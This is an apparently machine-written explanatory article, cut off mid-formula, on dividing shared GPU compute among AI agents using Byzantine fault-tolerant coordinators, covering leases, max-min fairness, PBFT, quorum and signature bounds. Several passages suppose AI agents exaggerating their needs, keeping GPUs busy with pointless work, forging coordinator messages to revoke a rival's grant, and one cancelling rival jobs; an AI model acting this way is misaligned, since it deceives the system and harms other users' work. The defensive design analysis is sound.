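# Allocating Shared Compute among AI Agents When Some Participants Are Byzantine

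## The compute coordinator, its agents and the ways they can lie

A compute coordinator is a service that divides a limited pool of processors among programs that together request more than the pool holds. Universities and companies have long run such services for people who submit jobs. The clients can also be AI agents, each asking for compute on a user's behalf. In *Worse Together* (2026), for instance, 4 to 16 researchers each give an agent a queue of jobs, and the agents share one overnight token budget that is too small to cover them all.

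An agent may ask for more compute than its work requires. One of the machines that run the coordinator may send different answers to different recipients, and anyone with access to the network may try to send orders in the coordinator's name. Computer scientists have studied lying machines since about 1980, under the name Byzantine agreement, and have proved how many a group can contain and still reach a single decision. These theorems apply to the machines that jointly run the coordinator and do not cover an agent that exaggerates its needs.

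### From request to expiry

An agent requests an amount of compute for a period of time. The coordinator compares the request with the others and decides whether to issue a grant, which gives the agent a set amount of compute for a set time. When the grant expires, the compute returns to the pool.

Slurm, an open-source job scheduler for Linux clusters, works roughly like this. According to SchedMD, the company behind it, a central program monitors machines and work, a smaller program on each machine waits for jobs and runs them, and a queue holds work that cannot start yet. Administrators can choose not to set a time limit. Slurm's sample configuration gives one group of machines a limit of 30 minutes and another group no limit.

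Expiry lets the coordinator recover compute from an agent that has crashed or lost its connection, without contacting it. Gray and Cheriton (*Leases*, 1989) developed the idea for computers that keep local copies of shared files. A lease gives its holder certain rights for a limited period. Shorter leases reduce the wait after a failure, but renewing them more often adds traffic. In one of their cases, a 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to a tenth of its level with no lease. Compute grants usually run much longer, but the trade-off is the same.

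The holder must also count a shorter term than the issuer does. If the issuer's term is t_s, the holder can safely rely on

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε),

where m_prop is the travel time of a message, m_proc the time that each end spends processing it, and ε an allowance for clocks that disagree. An agent that stops at t_c has left the GPU before the coordinator hands it to someone else. This works for agents that crash or lose messages, and Gray and Cheriton limit their guarantee to failures of that sort. An agent that ignores the deadline carries on computing unless the machine that holds the GPU cuts it off.

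### Twelve GPUs, three agents, four replicas

Suppose the pool holds 12 GPUs. Agents A, B and C need 2, 4 and 10 of them, 16 in all. Four machines, called replicas, jointly run the coordinator, and at most one may be Byzantine, meaning it can do anything. In the usual notation, n = 4 and f = 1.

The coordinator divides the GPUs by max-min fairness. It raises all agents' shares equally, stops raising an agent's share when it meets the agent's stated need, and divides the remaining GPUs among the others.

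| Step | A | B | C | GPUs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise all three shares to 2; A has what it asked for | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Raise B and C to 4; B has what it asked for | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Give the remainder to C | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

A, B and C end up with 2, 4 and 6 GPUs. C is still four short, but it could get a seventh only if A or B, which both have fewer, gave one up. A division is max-min fair when nobody can gain except at the expense of someone who has no more than they do. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues illustrate the rule in *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* with three users of one processor. One wants no more than 20 percent, so the other two get 40 percent each. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) describes max-min fairness as the de facto policy for sharing a single resource. It also says the rule gives users no reason to misreport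 their needs, assuming those needs do not change over time.

In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), the client sends its request to one of the four replicas, the primary, which passes it to the other three. The replicas agree on the order in which to handle requests, then each carries out the operation and replies directly to the client. A grant counts as the coordinator's decision only if a quorum, here three of the four replicas, approves it. The client waits for f + 1 matching replies, here two. Since at most one replica is Byzantine, at least one of the two replies comes from an honest replica.

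The protocol requires replicas to be deterministic, meaning they must compute the same answer from the same starting state and requests. Max-min fairness meets this condition if the replicas also share a rule for which GPUs go to whom. Here, they number the GPUs from 1 to 12 and hand them out in alphabetical order, so A gets GPUs 1 and 2, B gets 3 to 6, and C gets 7 to 12.

### What "Byzantine" means

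The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Lamport wanted a story because he had noticed how much attention one about dining philosophers had brought to another problem in computing. He first made the generals Albanian, but changed this after a colleague pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

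In the story, the loyal generals follow the algorithm and the traitors do whatever they like. The most troublesome thing traitors can do is equivocate, which means sending conflicting messages to different recipients. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, showed that three processors can't tolerate one faulty one if it gives each of the other two a different account. Engineers had generally assumed that the two good processors would outvote it. In general, it takes 3f + 1 processors to tolerate f Byzantine ones, which is why the example has four replicas. Signatures and assumptions about timing can change the number.

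Engineers can assign probabilities to random failures, but under the Byzantine model they assume the worst. A machine that breaks at random will seldom produce the most damaging wrong answer, and two such machines will seldom produce the same wrong answer. Castro and Liskov allow for an adversary who coordinates all the faulty replicas, delays messages and slows down honest machines at the most harmful moments. Lecture slides from the University of Washington add that the adversary knows the protocol. The adversary still cannot delay honest machines for ever or break the cryptography.

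So f = 1 is a condition of the guarantee, not an estimate that a quarter of the replicas will fail. The guarantee covers any kind of misbehavior by one replica, but it no longer holds if two misbehave.

Calling a participant Byzantine doesn't imply that it intends harm. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a weak electrical signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1, so the faulty component equivocates by accident. A *strategic* participant departs from the rules only when it gains by doing so. A protocol that withstands f Byzantine replicas also withstands f strategic ones, but if every replica is strategic, all n could deviate, which is more than the protocol tolerates.

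### Three kinds of misconduct

The first lie is a false report of need. Suppose A needs 2 GPUs and asks for 4. Max-min fairness then gives all three agents 4 GPUs each, so A has two standing idle and C loses two that it could have used. C can't gain by exaggerating in the same way, because if A reports honestly, C gets 6 GPUs even if it claims to need 100. Agreement among the replicas doesn't prevent A's lie, since all four receive the same request and correctly compute the same answer. Lamport and colleagues describe this limit for faulty sensors. A device may supply meaningless values, and their algorithms can only ensure that every processor uses the same one. For important inputs they recommend several independent devices, such as a second radar. A coordinator rarely has a second, independent source for an agent's need. It can check afterwards whether the GPUs were busy, but a dishonest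 agent can keep them busy with pointless work.

The second is a replica that lies to the others. A honestly asks for 2, but the Byzantine replica is the primary, and it passes the request on as 2 to one replica and as 4 to another. If they simply acted on what they received, the replica that received 2 would compute 2, 4 and 6 and assign GPU 3 to B, while the one that received 4 would compute 4, 4 and 4 and assign GPU 3 to A. Two agents would then hold grants for the same GPU, which agreement protocols are designed to prevent.

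An agent can also equivocate by telling one replica that it needs 2 GPUs and another that it needs 4. The same protocols handle this by making all honest replicas settle on a single value for each request. That value can still be false. If A needs only 2 GPUs and the replicas settle on 4, A gets two GPUs that sit idle.

The third is impersonation. C sends B a message, supposedly from the coordinator, that withdraws B's grant and tells B to release GPUs 3 to 6. If B complies, it loses its compute even though every replica was honest and none of them had decided to withdraw the grant. Authentication protects against this. Lamport and colleagues assume that the receiver of a message knows who sent it. Castro and Liskov use digital signatures, and a client accepts a result only when f + 1 replicas have signed matching replies. In the example, C would therefore have to forge at least one honest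 replica's signature, even with the Byzantine replica's help. Slurm also uses signatures. Users start the individual steps of a job themselves, so a command to run a step doesn't necessarily come from the coordinator. The central program therefore signs a credential showing that the step may run on those particular machines. Signatures don't protect an agent that obeys a message without checking them.

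### Whom the threshold counts

Castro and Liskov separate the replicas that run the protocol from the clients that send requests to it, and f counts only replicas. If A, B and C all lie about their needs, the example still has no Byzantine replicas. The guarantee of consistent decisions holds no matter how many clients are faulty, even when they collude with faulty replicas.

The two-thirds threshold in the theorems therefore applies to the replicas, not the agents. The number of honest or dishonest agents doesn't affect whether the replicas can agree, as long as the replicas can keep up with the traffic. The two roles are easy to confuse because the generals in the original story have both. Each general reports what he saw of the enemy, as an agent supplies input, and helps make the decision, as a replica does.

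Some designs combine the two roles. If A, B and C had no separate coordinator and divided the compute among themselves by exchanging votes, each agent would be both a client and a replica, and the threshold would apply to the agents. Three agents using ordinary unsigned messages could not tolerate even one Byzantine member.

### Safety, liveness and message delay

Safety means that the coordinator never makes a wrong decision, and liveness means that it eventually makes a decision. For Castro and Liskov, a safe replicated service behaves like a central machine that carries out operations one at a time, and a live one eventually answers its clients. In the example, granting GPU 3 to both A and B for the same hour would violate safety, and never answering C's request would violate liveness. A coordinator can easily achieve either property alone, safety by never granting anything or liveness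 by approving every request on arrival.

"Wrong" has a narrow sense here. The 4, 4, 4 division that followed from A's false report violates neither property.

What a protocol can guarantee depends on what its designers assume about message delay. Suppose replica 3 has been silent for a minute. In a *synchronous* system, every message arrives within a known bound. If that bound is one second, the other replicas can conclude that replica 3 is faulty. In an *asynchronous* system there is no bound, so replica 3 may be honest and its message may still be on the way. In a *partially synchronous* system a bound exists, but either nobody knows its value or it holds only after some unknown time. The other replicas can guess that replica 3 has failed, but they must allow for the possibility that it hasn't.

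Castro and Liskov consider it dangerous to make safety depend on synchrony when attackers are present. An attacker can slow down honest machines until the others exclude them as faulty, which is generally easier than breaking into one. Castro and Liskov's protocol stays safe however long messages are delayed. It needs a timing assumption only for liveness, namely that message delay does not keep growing faster than time passes. They call their setting asynchronous, but by the definitions above, the assumption they make for liveness is closer to partial synchrony.

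### When one trusted coordinator is enough

Many pools do not need four replicas. One coordinator is enough if a single organisation owns the GPUs, all the users accept its decisions, and it can keep intruders off the machine that runs the coordinator. The coordinator puts all requests in a single order and issues every grant itself, so it does not have to reach agreement with other replicas. Slurm works this way, with one central manager and an optional backup that takes over if the manager fails. The backup protects against crashes but not against a manager that lies.

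Byzantine replication makes sense when no single operator has everyone's trust. Four companies that pool their GPUs could each run one replica, so that no company could issue grants on its own. The slowdown can be small. Castro and Liskov measured a replicated file service that ran only 3 percent slower than an ordinary one, although that was in normal operation and in 1999. The organisational burden is probably greater. Their analysis assumes that replicas fail independently, and to make that plausible under attack they recommend different implementations, operating systems, root passwords and administrators. If all four replicas run the same program under one administrator, one break-in may compromise them all. Every replica also receives every agent's requests, and the protocol does not stop a faulty replica from leaking them.

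With a single coordinator, an intruder who compromises it controls every grant, and a crash stops new grants until a backup takes over. False reports of need do as much harm as in the replicated design. Impersonation is somewhat easier, because a forger needs only one convincing identity instead of several.

The coordinator also needs to limit what each agent is permitted to do. Castro and Liskov point out that a faulty client with write access to a shared file can fill it with garbage. Their remedy is access control, in which the service checks who is making a request and refuses operations that client has no right to perform. With shared compute, the equivalent harm is cancelling rival jobs, which an agent did in June 2026. If the rules allow any agent to cancel any job, such a request is valid, and four replicas will agree to carry it out just as a single machine would.

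## Theorems on how many lying replicas a coordinator survives

The four replicas in the example issue consistent grants only if they all start from the same figures. In 1980 Pease and colleagues stated this requirement as a mathematical problem. Each of n processors holds a private value, such as a clock reading. The processors exchange messages in pairs, and at the end every honest one must hold the same list, with one value for each processor. The entry for an honest processor must be its true value, but the entry for a faulty processor can be anything. The honest processors do not need to identify the faulty ones.

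Two years later Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to a single sender, a commander who gives an order to his lieutenants. In a coordinator, the commander is a replica that passes on an agent's request, and the lieutenants are the other replicas. Call the replicas R1 to R4, and suppose R1 passes on A's request for 2 GPUs. A solution must meet two conditions:

- Agreement: all honest recipients use the same figure for A's request.
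- Validity: if R1 is honest, all honest recipients use the figure that R1 sent.

Agreement and validity are each easy to meet alone. Replicas would agree if they always took A's request to be zero, and they would satisfy validity if they used whatever R1 told them. A method that meets both conditions, run once with each replica as commander, produces the full list that Pease and colleagues asked for. Replicas that apply the same allocation rule to the same list then make the same grants.

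### Why three replicas are not enough

Suppose one of three replicas is Byzantine. R1 sends A's figure to R2 and R3, and R3 then sends R2 a report of the figure it received. The table compares the case where R3 lies with the case where R1 lies.

| Message | R3 is lying | R1 is lying |
|---|---|---|
| R1 to R2 | "A wants 4" | "A wants 4" |
| R1 to R3 | "A wants 4" | "A wants 2" |
| R3 to R2 | "R1 told me 2" | "R1 told me 2" |

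R2 receives the same two messages in both cases. If R3 is lying, R1 is honest, so validity requires R2 to use 4. Since R2 can't tell the cases apart, it must also use 4 when R1 is lying. By the same reasoning, if R1 tells R3 2, R3 must use 2, whatever R2 reports. So when R1 lies, R2 uses 4 and R3 uses 2, which means the honest replicas disagree and GPU 3 again goes to both A and B.

Further questions don't help, and Pease and colleagues prove the result even for an unlimited number of rounds. R1 can keep treating R2 as an honest replica that had sent 4 would, and R3 as one that had sent 2 would. Anything R2 and R3 tell each other could also have come from a liar. Lamport and colleagues warn readers not to trust the short version of this argument, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. The rigorous proof in the 1980 paper specifies every message in three scenarios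 and shows that each honest group sees the same thing in two of them.

The impossibility result for three replicas extends to larger groups. Suppose a protocol let six replicas tolerate two liars. Three machines could then run two replicas each. If one machine lied, only two replicas would be lying, so the four on the honest machines would still agree on one figure. The two honest machines could adopt that figure, so three machines would have tolerated one liar, which is impossible. The same argument works whenever the replicas can be split among three machines with at most f on each, so it rules out tolerating f liars with n ≤ 3f replicas.

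A coordinator therefore needs n ≥ 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f liars, which means four replicas for one liar, seven for two and ten for three. A fifth or sixth replica doesn't let the group tolerate a second liar. Castro and Liskov point out that such extra replicas only slow the service down, since the group exchanges more and larger messages.

Accepting figures that are only close doesn't lower the threshold either. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. If three generals could do this with one traitor among them, the commander could use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". These times are far enough apart that the lieutenants could work out a single exact order by asking each other at most one question. Three generals can't agree on an exact order when one is a traitor, so they can't agree on an approximate time.

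### Four replicas and one liar, message by message

With a fourth replica, a simple algorithm works. Lamport and colleagues call it the oral-messages algorithm, because the sender of an oral message controls everything in it and can misreport what others said. Besides identifiable senders, they assume that the network delivers every message correctly and that the receiver can tell when an expected message is missing. The algorithm has three steps:

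1. R1 sends its figure to R2, R3 and R4.
2. Each of the three tells the other two what it received from R1.
3. Each of the three now has three reports and uses the majority figure. If there is no majority, it uses a default, here zero. It also counts a missing report as zero.

First suppose that R4 is the liar. R1 sends 2 to all three recipients. R2 and R3 pass on 2, but R4 tells R2 that it heard 4 and tells R3 that it heard 10.

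| Recipient | From R1 | From R2 | From R3 | From R4 | Figure used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | 2 | – | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| R3 | 2 | 2 | – | 10 | 2 |

Each honest recipient has one false report and two true ones, so R4 can't change the outcome, whatever it says.

Now suppose R1 is the liar and sends "2" to R2 but "4" to R3 and R4. The three recipients are honest and pass on what they received.

| Recipient | From R1 | From R2 | From R3 | From R4 | Figure used |
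|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | 2 | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| R3 | 4 | 2 | – | 4 | 4 |
| R4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | – | 4 |

All three hold one 2 and two 4s, so they agree. If R1 had sent 2, 4 and 10, they would have found no majority and all used zero. A would have received nothing, B 4 GPUs and C 8, but no GPU would have gone to two agents.

A asked for 2 in both of these runs, and the lying commander changed that to 4 or zero. Validity doesn't forbid this, because it only applies when the commander is honest. One remedy is for A to send its request to all four replicas, each of which then acts as commander once. The honest replicas all get the same list of four reports, at least three of which are 2, and take the majority. If A sends different requests to different replicas, the honest ones still share one list and draw the same conclusion from it. The four runs take nine messages each, or 36 per request.

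Two liars among seven replicas require another round of relaying, because a replica that passes on a figure can now tell different replicas different things about what it heard. In the general algorithm, each recipient becomes the commander of a smaller run of the same algorithm and sends its figure to the remaining replicas. The recursion takes f + 1 rounds in total.

The proof is by induction on f. If the original commander is lying, at most f − 1 liars remain among the other n − 1 replicas. Since n − 1 is greater than 3(f − 1), the induction hypothesis covers the smaller runs, and all honest replicas collect the same reports. If the commander is honest, the smaller runs may still contain all f liars, but a separate lemma shows that reports from honest replicas are still received correctly. Those reports are in the majority and contain the correct figure.

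The number of messages the algorithm sends grows quickly with the number of replicas. The last round alone takes (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages, which is 6 for four replicas, 120 for seven and 3,024 for ten.

### Why two conflicting grants cannot both win approval

A grant needs a quorum's approval, and an honest replica never approves two grants that conflict. A quorum has to be large enough that any two share an honest replica, but small enough that the liars can't block every grant by staying silent. With four replicas and one liar, only a quorum of three meets both requirements.

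| Quorum size | Could two conflicting grants both pass? | Could one silent replica block every grant? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes, for example with R1 and R2 against R3 and R4 | No |
| 3 | No, any two quorums share two replicas, of which at least one is honest | No |
| 4 | No | Yes |

In general, a group of 3f + 1 replicas uses quorums of 2f + 1. Two quorums have 2(2f + 1) = 4f + 2 members in total, but there are only 3f + 1 replicas, so the quorums share at least f + 1 of them. At most f of those are Byzantine, so at least one honest replica is in both quorums.

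Suppose R4 is Byzantine and approves two grants of GPU 3, one to A and one to B. R1 and R2 also approve the grant to A, giving it three approvals. The grant to B has approvals from only R3 and R4. It lacks a third because R1 and R2 have already approved the grant to A and refuse to approve another.

Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), also derive the 3f + 1 bound using quorums. A service with n replicas, up to f of them faulty, can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the faulty replicas may never answer. Two sets of n − f replicas may have only n − 2f in common, and f of those may be lying, since the silent replicas may have been honest but slow. The two sets are certain to share an honest replica only if n − 3f is greater than zero, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

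Quorums prevent conflicting grants, but they don't ensure that any grant passes. If R1 approves A's claim to GPU 3, R2 and R3 approve B's, and R4 doesn't respond, neither claim gets the three approvals it needs. The replicas need a proposer that puts forward one grant at a time, and a way to replace it if it fails.

### From a single decision to a running service

State machine replication turns agreement on single values into a continuous service. The service consists of a *state*, here the list of GPUs and current grants, and operations that change it. Because the replicas are deterministic and start in the same state, they only have to agree on the order of operations.

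The order of operations matters even when nobody lies. Suppose two of the operations are "record C's request" and "divide the pool". A replica that records the request first gives 6 GPUs to C, while one that divides the pool first gives 2 to A and 4 to B and leaves the other 6 idle.

Clocks are a further difficulty because grants expire and no two replicas read exactly the same time. If each replica used its own clock, their lists would diverge. In Castro and Liskov's 1999 design, the primary can attach a proposed time to a request it passes on, and the other replicas check that the time is acceptable. Alternatively, the primary collects proposed times from 2f + 1 replicas and every replica uses the median. At most f of those proposals are false, so the median can't lie outside the range of the honest ones. Two runs of a language model may give different answers, so a coordinator that used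 one to divide the GPUs could apply the first method, with one replica proposing a division and the others checking it against a fixed rule.

In Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT, replicas agree on the order of operations in three phases. A *view* is a period in which one replica is the primary and the others are backups. Suppose R1 is the primary and receives the operation "divide the pool".

In the *pre-prepare* phase, R1 gives the operation the next free number, say 57, and announces this to the backups. A backup accepts the announcement only if it has not already accepted a different operation as number 57 in this view.

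In the *prepare* phase, each backup that accepted the announcement sends a prepare message to all the other replicas. A replica that holds the announcement and 2f matching prepare messages from backups (two here) has proof that a quorum of three supports this numbering. Castro and Liskov call these messages a prepared certificate. Any two quorums share an honest replica, so no other operation can obtain a certificate for number 57 in the same view.

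A replica can't carry out the operation yet, since it may be the only one with a certificate. If R1 then failed, its successor might not learn of the certificate and could assign number 57 to a different operation. So in the *commit* phase, each replica that holds a certificate notifies all the others, then waits until 2f + 1 replicas, including itself, have reported holding one. This guarantees that at least f + 1 honest replicas hold certificates. The replica then carries out operation 57 once it has finished operations 1 to 56, and replies to the agent.

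With four replicas, one operation takes at most 3 pre-prepare, 9 prepare and 12 commit messages, not counting the request and the replies. Adding replicas doesn't change the number of phases, as long as the primary is honest.

The time replication adds depends on how much other work an operation involves. In Castro and Liskov's 1999 tests, a replicated file system took 26 percent longer on a software-development workload than the same system without replication. An operation that did nothing took 3.35 milliseconds with replication and 0.82 without. Dividing a few GPUs is closer to the second test because the calculation is tiny, but a delay of about 2.5 milliseconds, measured on 1990s hardware, hardly matters for a grant that lasts an hour.

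### Replacing a faulty primary

A Byzantine primary can refuse to number requests, or give different numbers to different backups. It can't make the honest replicas disagree, because it can't obtain quorums for two operations under one number, but it can halt the service. Each backup therefore starts a timer when it receives a valid request. If the timer runs out before the backup has carried out the request, the backup stops taking part in the current view and sends a view-change message, which includes its prepared certificates. The next replica in a fixed rotation becomes the primary.

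The new primary, R2 in the example, collects view-change messages from 2f + 1 replicas, itself included. For each sequence number, it keeps the operation whose certificate comes from the latest view. If no replica reports a certificate for a number, it assigns that number an operation that does nothing. The backups repeat this selection and reject the new primary's version if it differs from theirs.

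An operation that an honest replica has already carried out survives the change of primary. At least f + 1 honest replicas held certificates for it, and the 2f + 1 replicas that report to the new primary must include at least one of them. If R3 had already told A that it could use GPUs 1 and 2 when R1 failed, R2 would have to keep that division under number 57. A lying replica can't replace it with an invented certificate, because a certificate consists of other replicas' signed messages.

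Lying replicas also can't force endless changes of primary. A view change requires messages from at least f + 1 replicas, so the f liars can't start one alone while the primary is working correctly. Because the role of primary rotates, at most f Byzantine primaries can serve in a row. Replicas wait twice as long after each failed view change, so an honest but slow primary eventually gets enough time. This part of the protocol depends on assumptions about message delay.

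A primary could also be unfair by serving A and B promptly and leaving C's requests in the queue. In the 2002 version of the protocol, backups queue requests in order of arrival and stop the timer only when the first one has been executed, so a primary that kept passing over C would lose its position. But the timers enforce only the order of service, and the allocation rule determines how many GPUs C receives.

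Castro and Liskov had specified view changes and proved them correct, but their 1999 software did not yet include them, so their measurements leave out the overhead of recovering from a bad primary. In 2002 they reported file systems with four and seven replicas that ran between 2 percent faster and 24 percent slower than ordinary, unreplicated ones.

### The least it can cost

The oral-messages algorithm takes f + 1 rounds, and no algorithm can guarantee agreement in fewer. Fischer and Lynch proved this for unsigned messages. Dolev and Strong extended the proof to all messages, including signed ones, in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (1982). The bound holds even if the faulty processors send no false messages and only fail to pass messages on.

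The proof that f rounds are too few links possible runs of an algorithm in a chain. For each pair of neighbouring runs, some honest processor can't tell them apart, so it must reach the same decision in both, and agreement requires the other honest processors to reach that decision too. If the algorithm has only f rounds, the chain connects a run in which an honest sender sends 2 to one in which an honest sender sends 4. The decision would have to be the same at both ends, which contradicts validity.

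This bound applies to PBFT even though PBFT has only three phases, because the bound concerns the worst case. If the first f primaries are all Byzantine, the replicas don't get an honest primary until the (f + 1)th view.

Dolev and Strong also gave an algorithm for unsigned messages that avoids the rapid growth in messages of the oral-messages algorithm. Its message count grows at most as n⁵, but it takes 4f + 4 rounds. In the same year, Dolev and Reischuk (1982) proved in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement* that any algorithm without signatures has some run with at least n(f + 1)/4 messages.

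To see why, compare two runs in which everyone is honest, one where the figure is 2 and one where it is 4. Suppose that R1 exchanges messages with no more than f other replicas across both runs. If those f replicas were Byzantine, they could treat R1 as in the run with 2 and everyone else as in the run with 4. R1 would then settle on 2 and the other honest replicas on 4. To prevent this, every replica must exchange messages with at least f + 1 others over the two runs. Adding this up for all n replicas gives n(f + 1), but that total counts each message at both ends and covers two runs, so one of the runs has at least n(f + 1)/4 messages.

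Since f can be almost a third of n, the minimum traffic grows with the square of the number of replicas. Signatures lower it, but it still grows with the square of f. Civit, Dzulfikar and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine consensus is Θ(n²)*, showed that a protocol can keep traffic quadratic in n once the network settles down, even if message delays are unpredictable before then. The best earlier protocols for that setting, such as HotStuff, needed on the order of n³ in the worst case, because all replicas contacted one another at every change of leader. In the 2023 protocol, they do so only once every f + 1 leaders and rely on their clocks in between.

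These bounds are for deterministic protocols. Protocols in which replicas make random choices can do better against some attackers. They still need on the order of f² messages on average if the attacker can take over a replica and then delete messages it has just sent, according to the research blog post *Byzantine Agreement Needs Quadratic Messages* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019). *Strong Efficiency Lower Bounds for Byzantine Agreement* (Ducros, Loss and Rambaud, 2026) calls that attacker arguably unrealistic and proves new lower bounds for some protocols against an attacker who can't delete messages.

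Quadratic growth in the number of messages is manageable for a coordinator with four or seven replicas, but becomes an obstacle when the agents themselves act as replicas. With 1,000 agents and f = 333, Dolev and Reischuk's minimum is 83,500 unsigned messages per decision, and the three phases of PBFT would take about two million.

The replicas also need enough links between them. Lamport and colleagues extended their algorithm to networks in which some pairs have no direct link, but with exactly 3f + 1 replicas it still requires a link between every pair. Dolev showed that the minimum for unsigned messages is 2f + 1 paths between every two replicas, with no intermediate replica on more than one path. The f liars can then corrupt at most f paths, and the majority delivers the true message. With only 2f paths, the liars could control half, and the receiver could not tell which half to believe.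 *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) proves both this limit and the 3f + 1 bound. Four replicas with one liar need three paths between every two, so each must have a direct link to all the others. Seven replicas with two liars need only five paths, so some pairs don't need a direct link.

Shared network equipment can undermine this arrangement. Lamport and colleagues recommend fixed lines between processors because a faulty switch that relays unsigned messages can alter them or forge messages from another processor. If all four replicas are connected through one such switch, it can disrupt all of them even if no replica is faulty.

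### One list of grants, and what it depends on

The theorems guarantee that a coordinator produces one consistent list of grants. If at most f replicas are Byzantine, every agent that waits for f + 1 matching replies receives its grant from that list. If the allocation rule never assigns a GPU twice, no two agents receive valid grants for the same GPU at the same time.

One liar above the limit is enough to break the guarantee. If R3 and R4 are both Byzantine, they can join R1 in approving GPU 3 for A and join R2 in approving it for B, so that both grants have three approvals.

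The longer a coordinator runs, the harder it is to stay within the limit. In the basic protocol, the limit f applies to every replica that fails during the system's life, so an attacker could eventually exceed it by taking over one replica a year. Castro and Liskov's 2002 version regularly restarts each replica with a clean copy of its software and new keys, so the limit applies only to failures within a short window, which can be a few minutes. The protocol restarts even replicas that seem healthy, because a compromised replica can behave correctly until the attacker controls enough of the others. Restarts don't help against a fault that all replicas share.

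Honest replicas must also compute exactly the same function, including how they break ties. Suppose five agents each ask for 3 of the 12 GPUs. Each gets 2, and two GPUs are left over. Max-min fairness doesn't determine who gets the extra ones, so the programmers have to add a rule. If R1's software gives GPU 11 to A and R2's gives it to B, a Byzantine R4 can send R1's answer to A and R2's answer to B. Each agent then has the two matching replies it needs to accept the grant, and both start work on GPU 11.

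## Theorems on signatures, forged orders and false identities

The oral-messages algorithm only works if the receiver of a message knows who sent it. More exactly, Lamport and colleagues require that a faulty processor be unable to impersonate a working one. Fixed lines between the replicas meet this requirement, but agents usually reach their coordinator over a shared network, where anyone can label a message as coming from the coordinator.

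If everyone trusts the name on each message, C can withdraw B's grant by forging two messages, one labelled R1 and the other R2, because B accepts any f + 1 matching replies. Adding replicas would barely slow C down, since even with 100 replicas and f = 33 it would need to send only 34 messages.

Impersonation also breaks agreement among the replicas. Suppose R1 reports that A wants 2, and R4, the only liar, tells R2 that it heard 4. R4 then sends R2 another 4 in R3's name. R2 has two reports that seem to come from R3, a 2 and a 4. If R2 discards both and counts R3's report as zero, its three reports are 2, 0 and 4. There is no majority, so R2 records A's request as zero, which violates validity.

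*Homonyms with forgeable identifiers* shows that, in a synchronous system with unsigned messages, a group tolerates f liars only if it has more than 2f + k names, where k is the number of names the liars can use, including their own. If R4 can use only its own name, the group needs the usual four replicas. If R4 can also use R3's name, the group needs five. If R4 can use every name, no number of replicas is enough.

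### Three replicas that sign their messages

A digital signature is a number that the sender computes from a message and a private key, and that others can check with a matching public key. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge an honest replica's signature or alter a signed message undetected, and that anyone can check a signature. They assume nothing about the liars' signatures, so liars may share their keys.

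Under these assumptions, three replicas can tolerate one liar. The earlier impossibility argument relied on R2 hearing "A wants 4" from R1 and "R1 told me 2" from R3, with no way to tell which of them had lied. Now R3 has to show a 2 signed by R1. If R1 is honest and signed only 4, R3 cannot produce one. If R3 produces a signed 2, R1 must have signed both figures, so R1 is the liar.

For one liar, the signed-messages algorithm works as follows:

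1. R1 signs its figure and sends it to R2 and R3.
2. R2 and R3 pass the signed figure on to each other.
3. Each of them lists the different figures that carry R1's signature. If there is exactly one, it uses that figure. Otherwise it uses zero.

Here is the run in which R1 lies:

| Recipient | From R1 | From the other recipient | Figures signed by R1 | Figure used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | 2 | 4 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
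| R3 | 4 | 2 | 2 and 4 | 0 |

R2 and R3 agree, and both know that R1 lied. They can use any rule that always gives the same answer for the same list, instead of taking a majority vote. Lamport and colleagues mention the median as one possibility.

### A liar that waits until the last round

With two liars, one of them can hold back a signed figure. Suppose R1 and R4 are lying and R2 and R3 are honest. R1 sends a signed 2 to R2 and R3, and secretly gives R4 a signed 4. R4 waits until the last round and then shows the 4 only to R2, which has no time left to warn R3. R2 has two figures and uses 0, while R3 has one and uses 2.

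The algorithm prevents this with chains of signatures. Each replica that relays a figure adds its own signature. In Dolev and Strong's version, a figure that arrives in round k counts only if k different replicas have signed it, and the algorithm runs for f + 1 rounds, which is three here.

| When R4 shows R2 the 4 | Signatures required | Signatures R4 has | What R2 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 2 | R1, R4 | Accepts it, adds its own signature and sends it to R3 in round 3 |
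| Round 3 | 3 | R1, R4 | Rejects it |

To get a 4 accepted in round 3, R4 would need a third signature from R2 or R3. An honest replica signs a figure only when sending it to every replica that hasn't yet signed it, so the other honest replica would see the 4 too. The same reasoning works for any f. A figure accepted in round f + 1 has f + 1 signatures, at most f of which belong to liars, so at least one honest replica has signed it and passed it on.

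This argument holds even when dishonest replicas outnumber honest ones. If five out of seven replicas are dishonest, the two honest ones still agree after six rounds. With fewer than f + 2 replicas the problem is trivial, because there may be only one honest replica, with no other honest replica to agree with.

Dolev and Strong also cut the number of messages. In the original signed-messages algorithm, replicas relay every new figure, and the total can reach 3,024 messages for ten replicas and three liars. Dolev and Strong's replicas relay only the first two figures they accept, since two are enough to prove that the sender lied. Each honest replica therefore sends at most two messages to any other, for a maximum of 180 with ten replicas. With one extra round, the group can choose f + 1 replicas as relays, and the others send messages only to them. At least one relay is honest, so every figure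 still gets through. For 100 replicas and three liars, this lowers the maximum from 19,800 messages to 1,560.

Signatures also reduce the number of links the replicas need. Lamport and colleagues require only that the honest replicas can all reach one another through honest replicas, instead of requiring 2f + 1 separate paths between every two replicas. Longer paths take more rounds, however. A faulty switch can't forge or alter signed messages, but it can still lose or delay them.

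The algorithm does need a synchronous network, because each replica has to know when a round is over. Lamport and colleagues calculate that a replica must wait for a message with k signatures until

T₀ + k(μ + τ),

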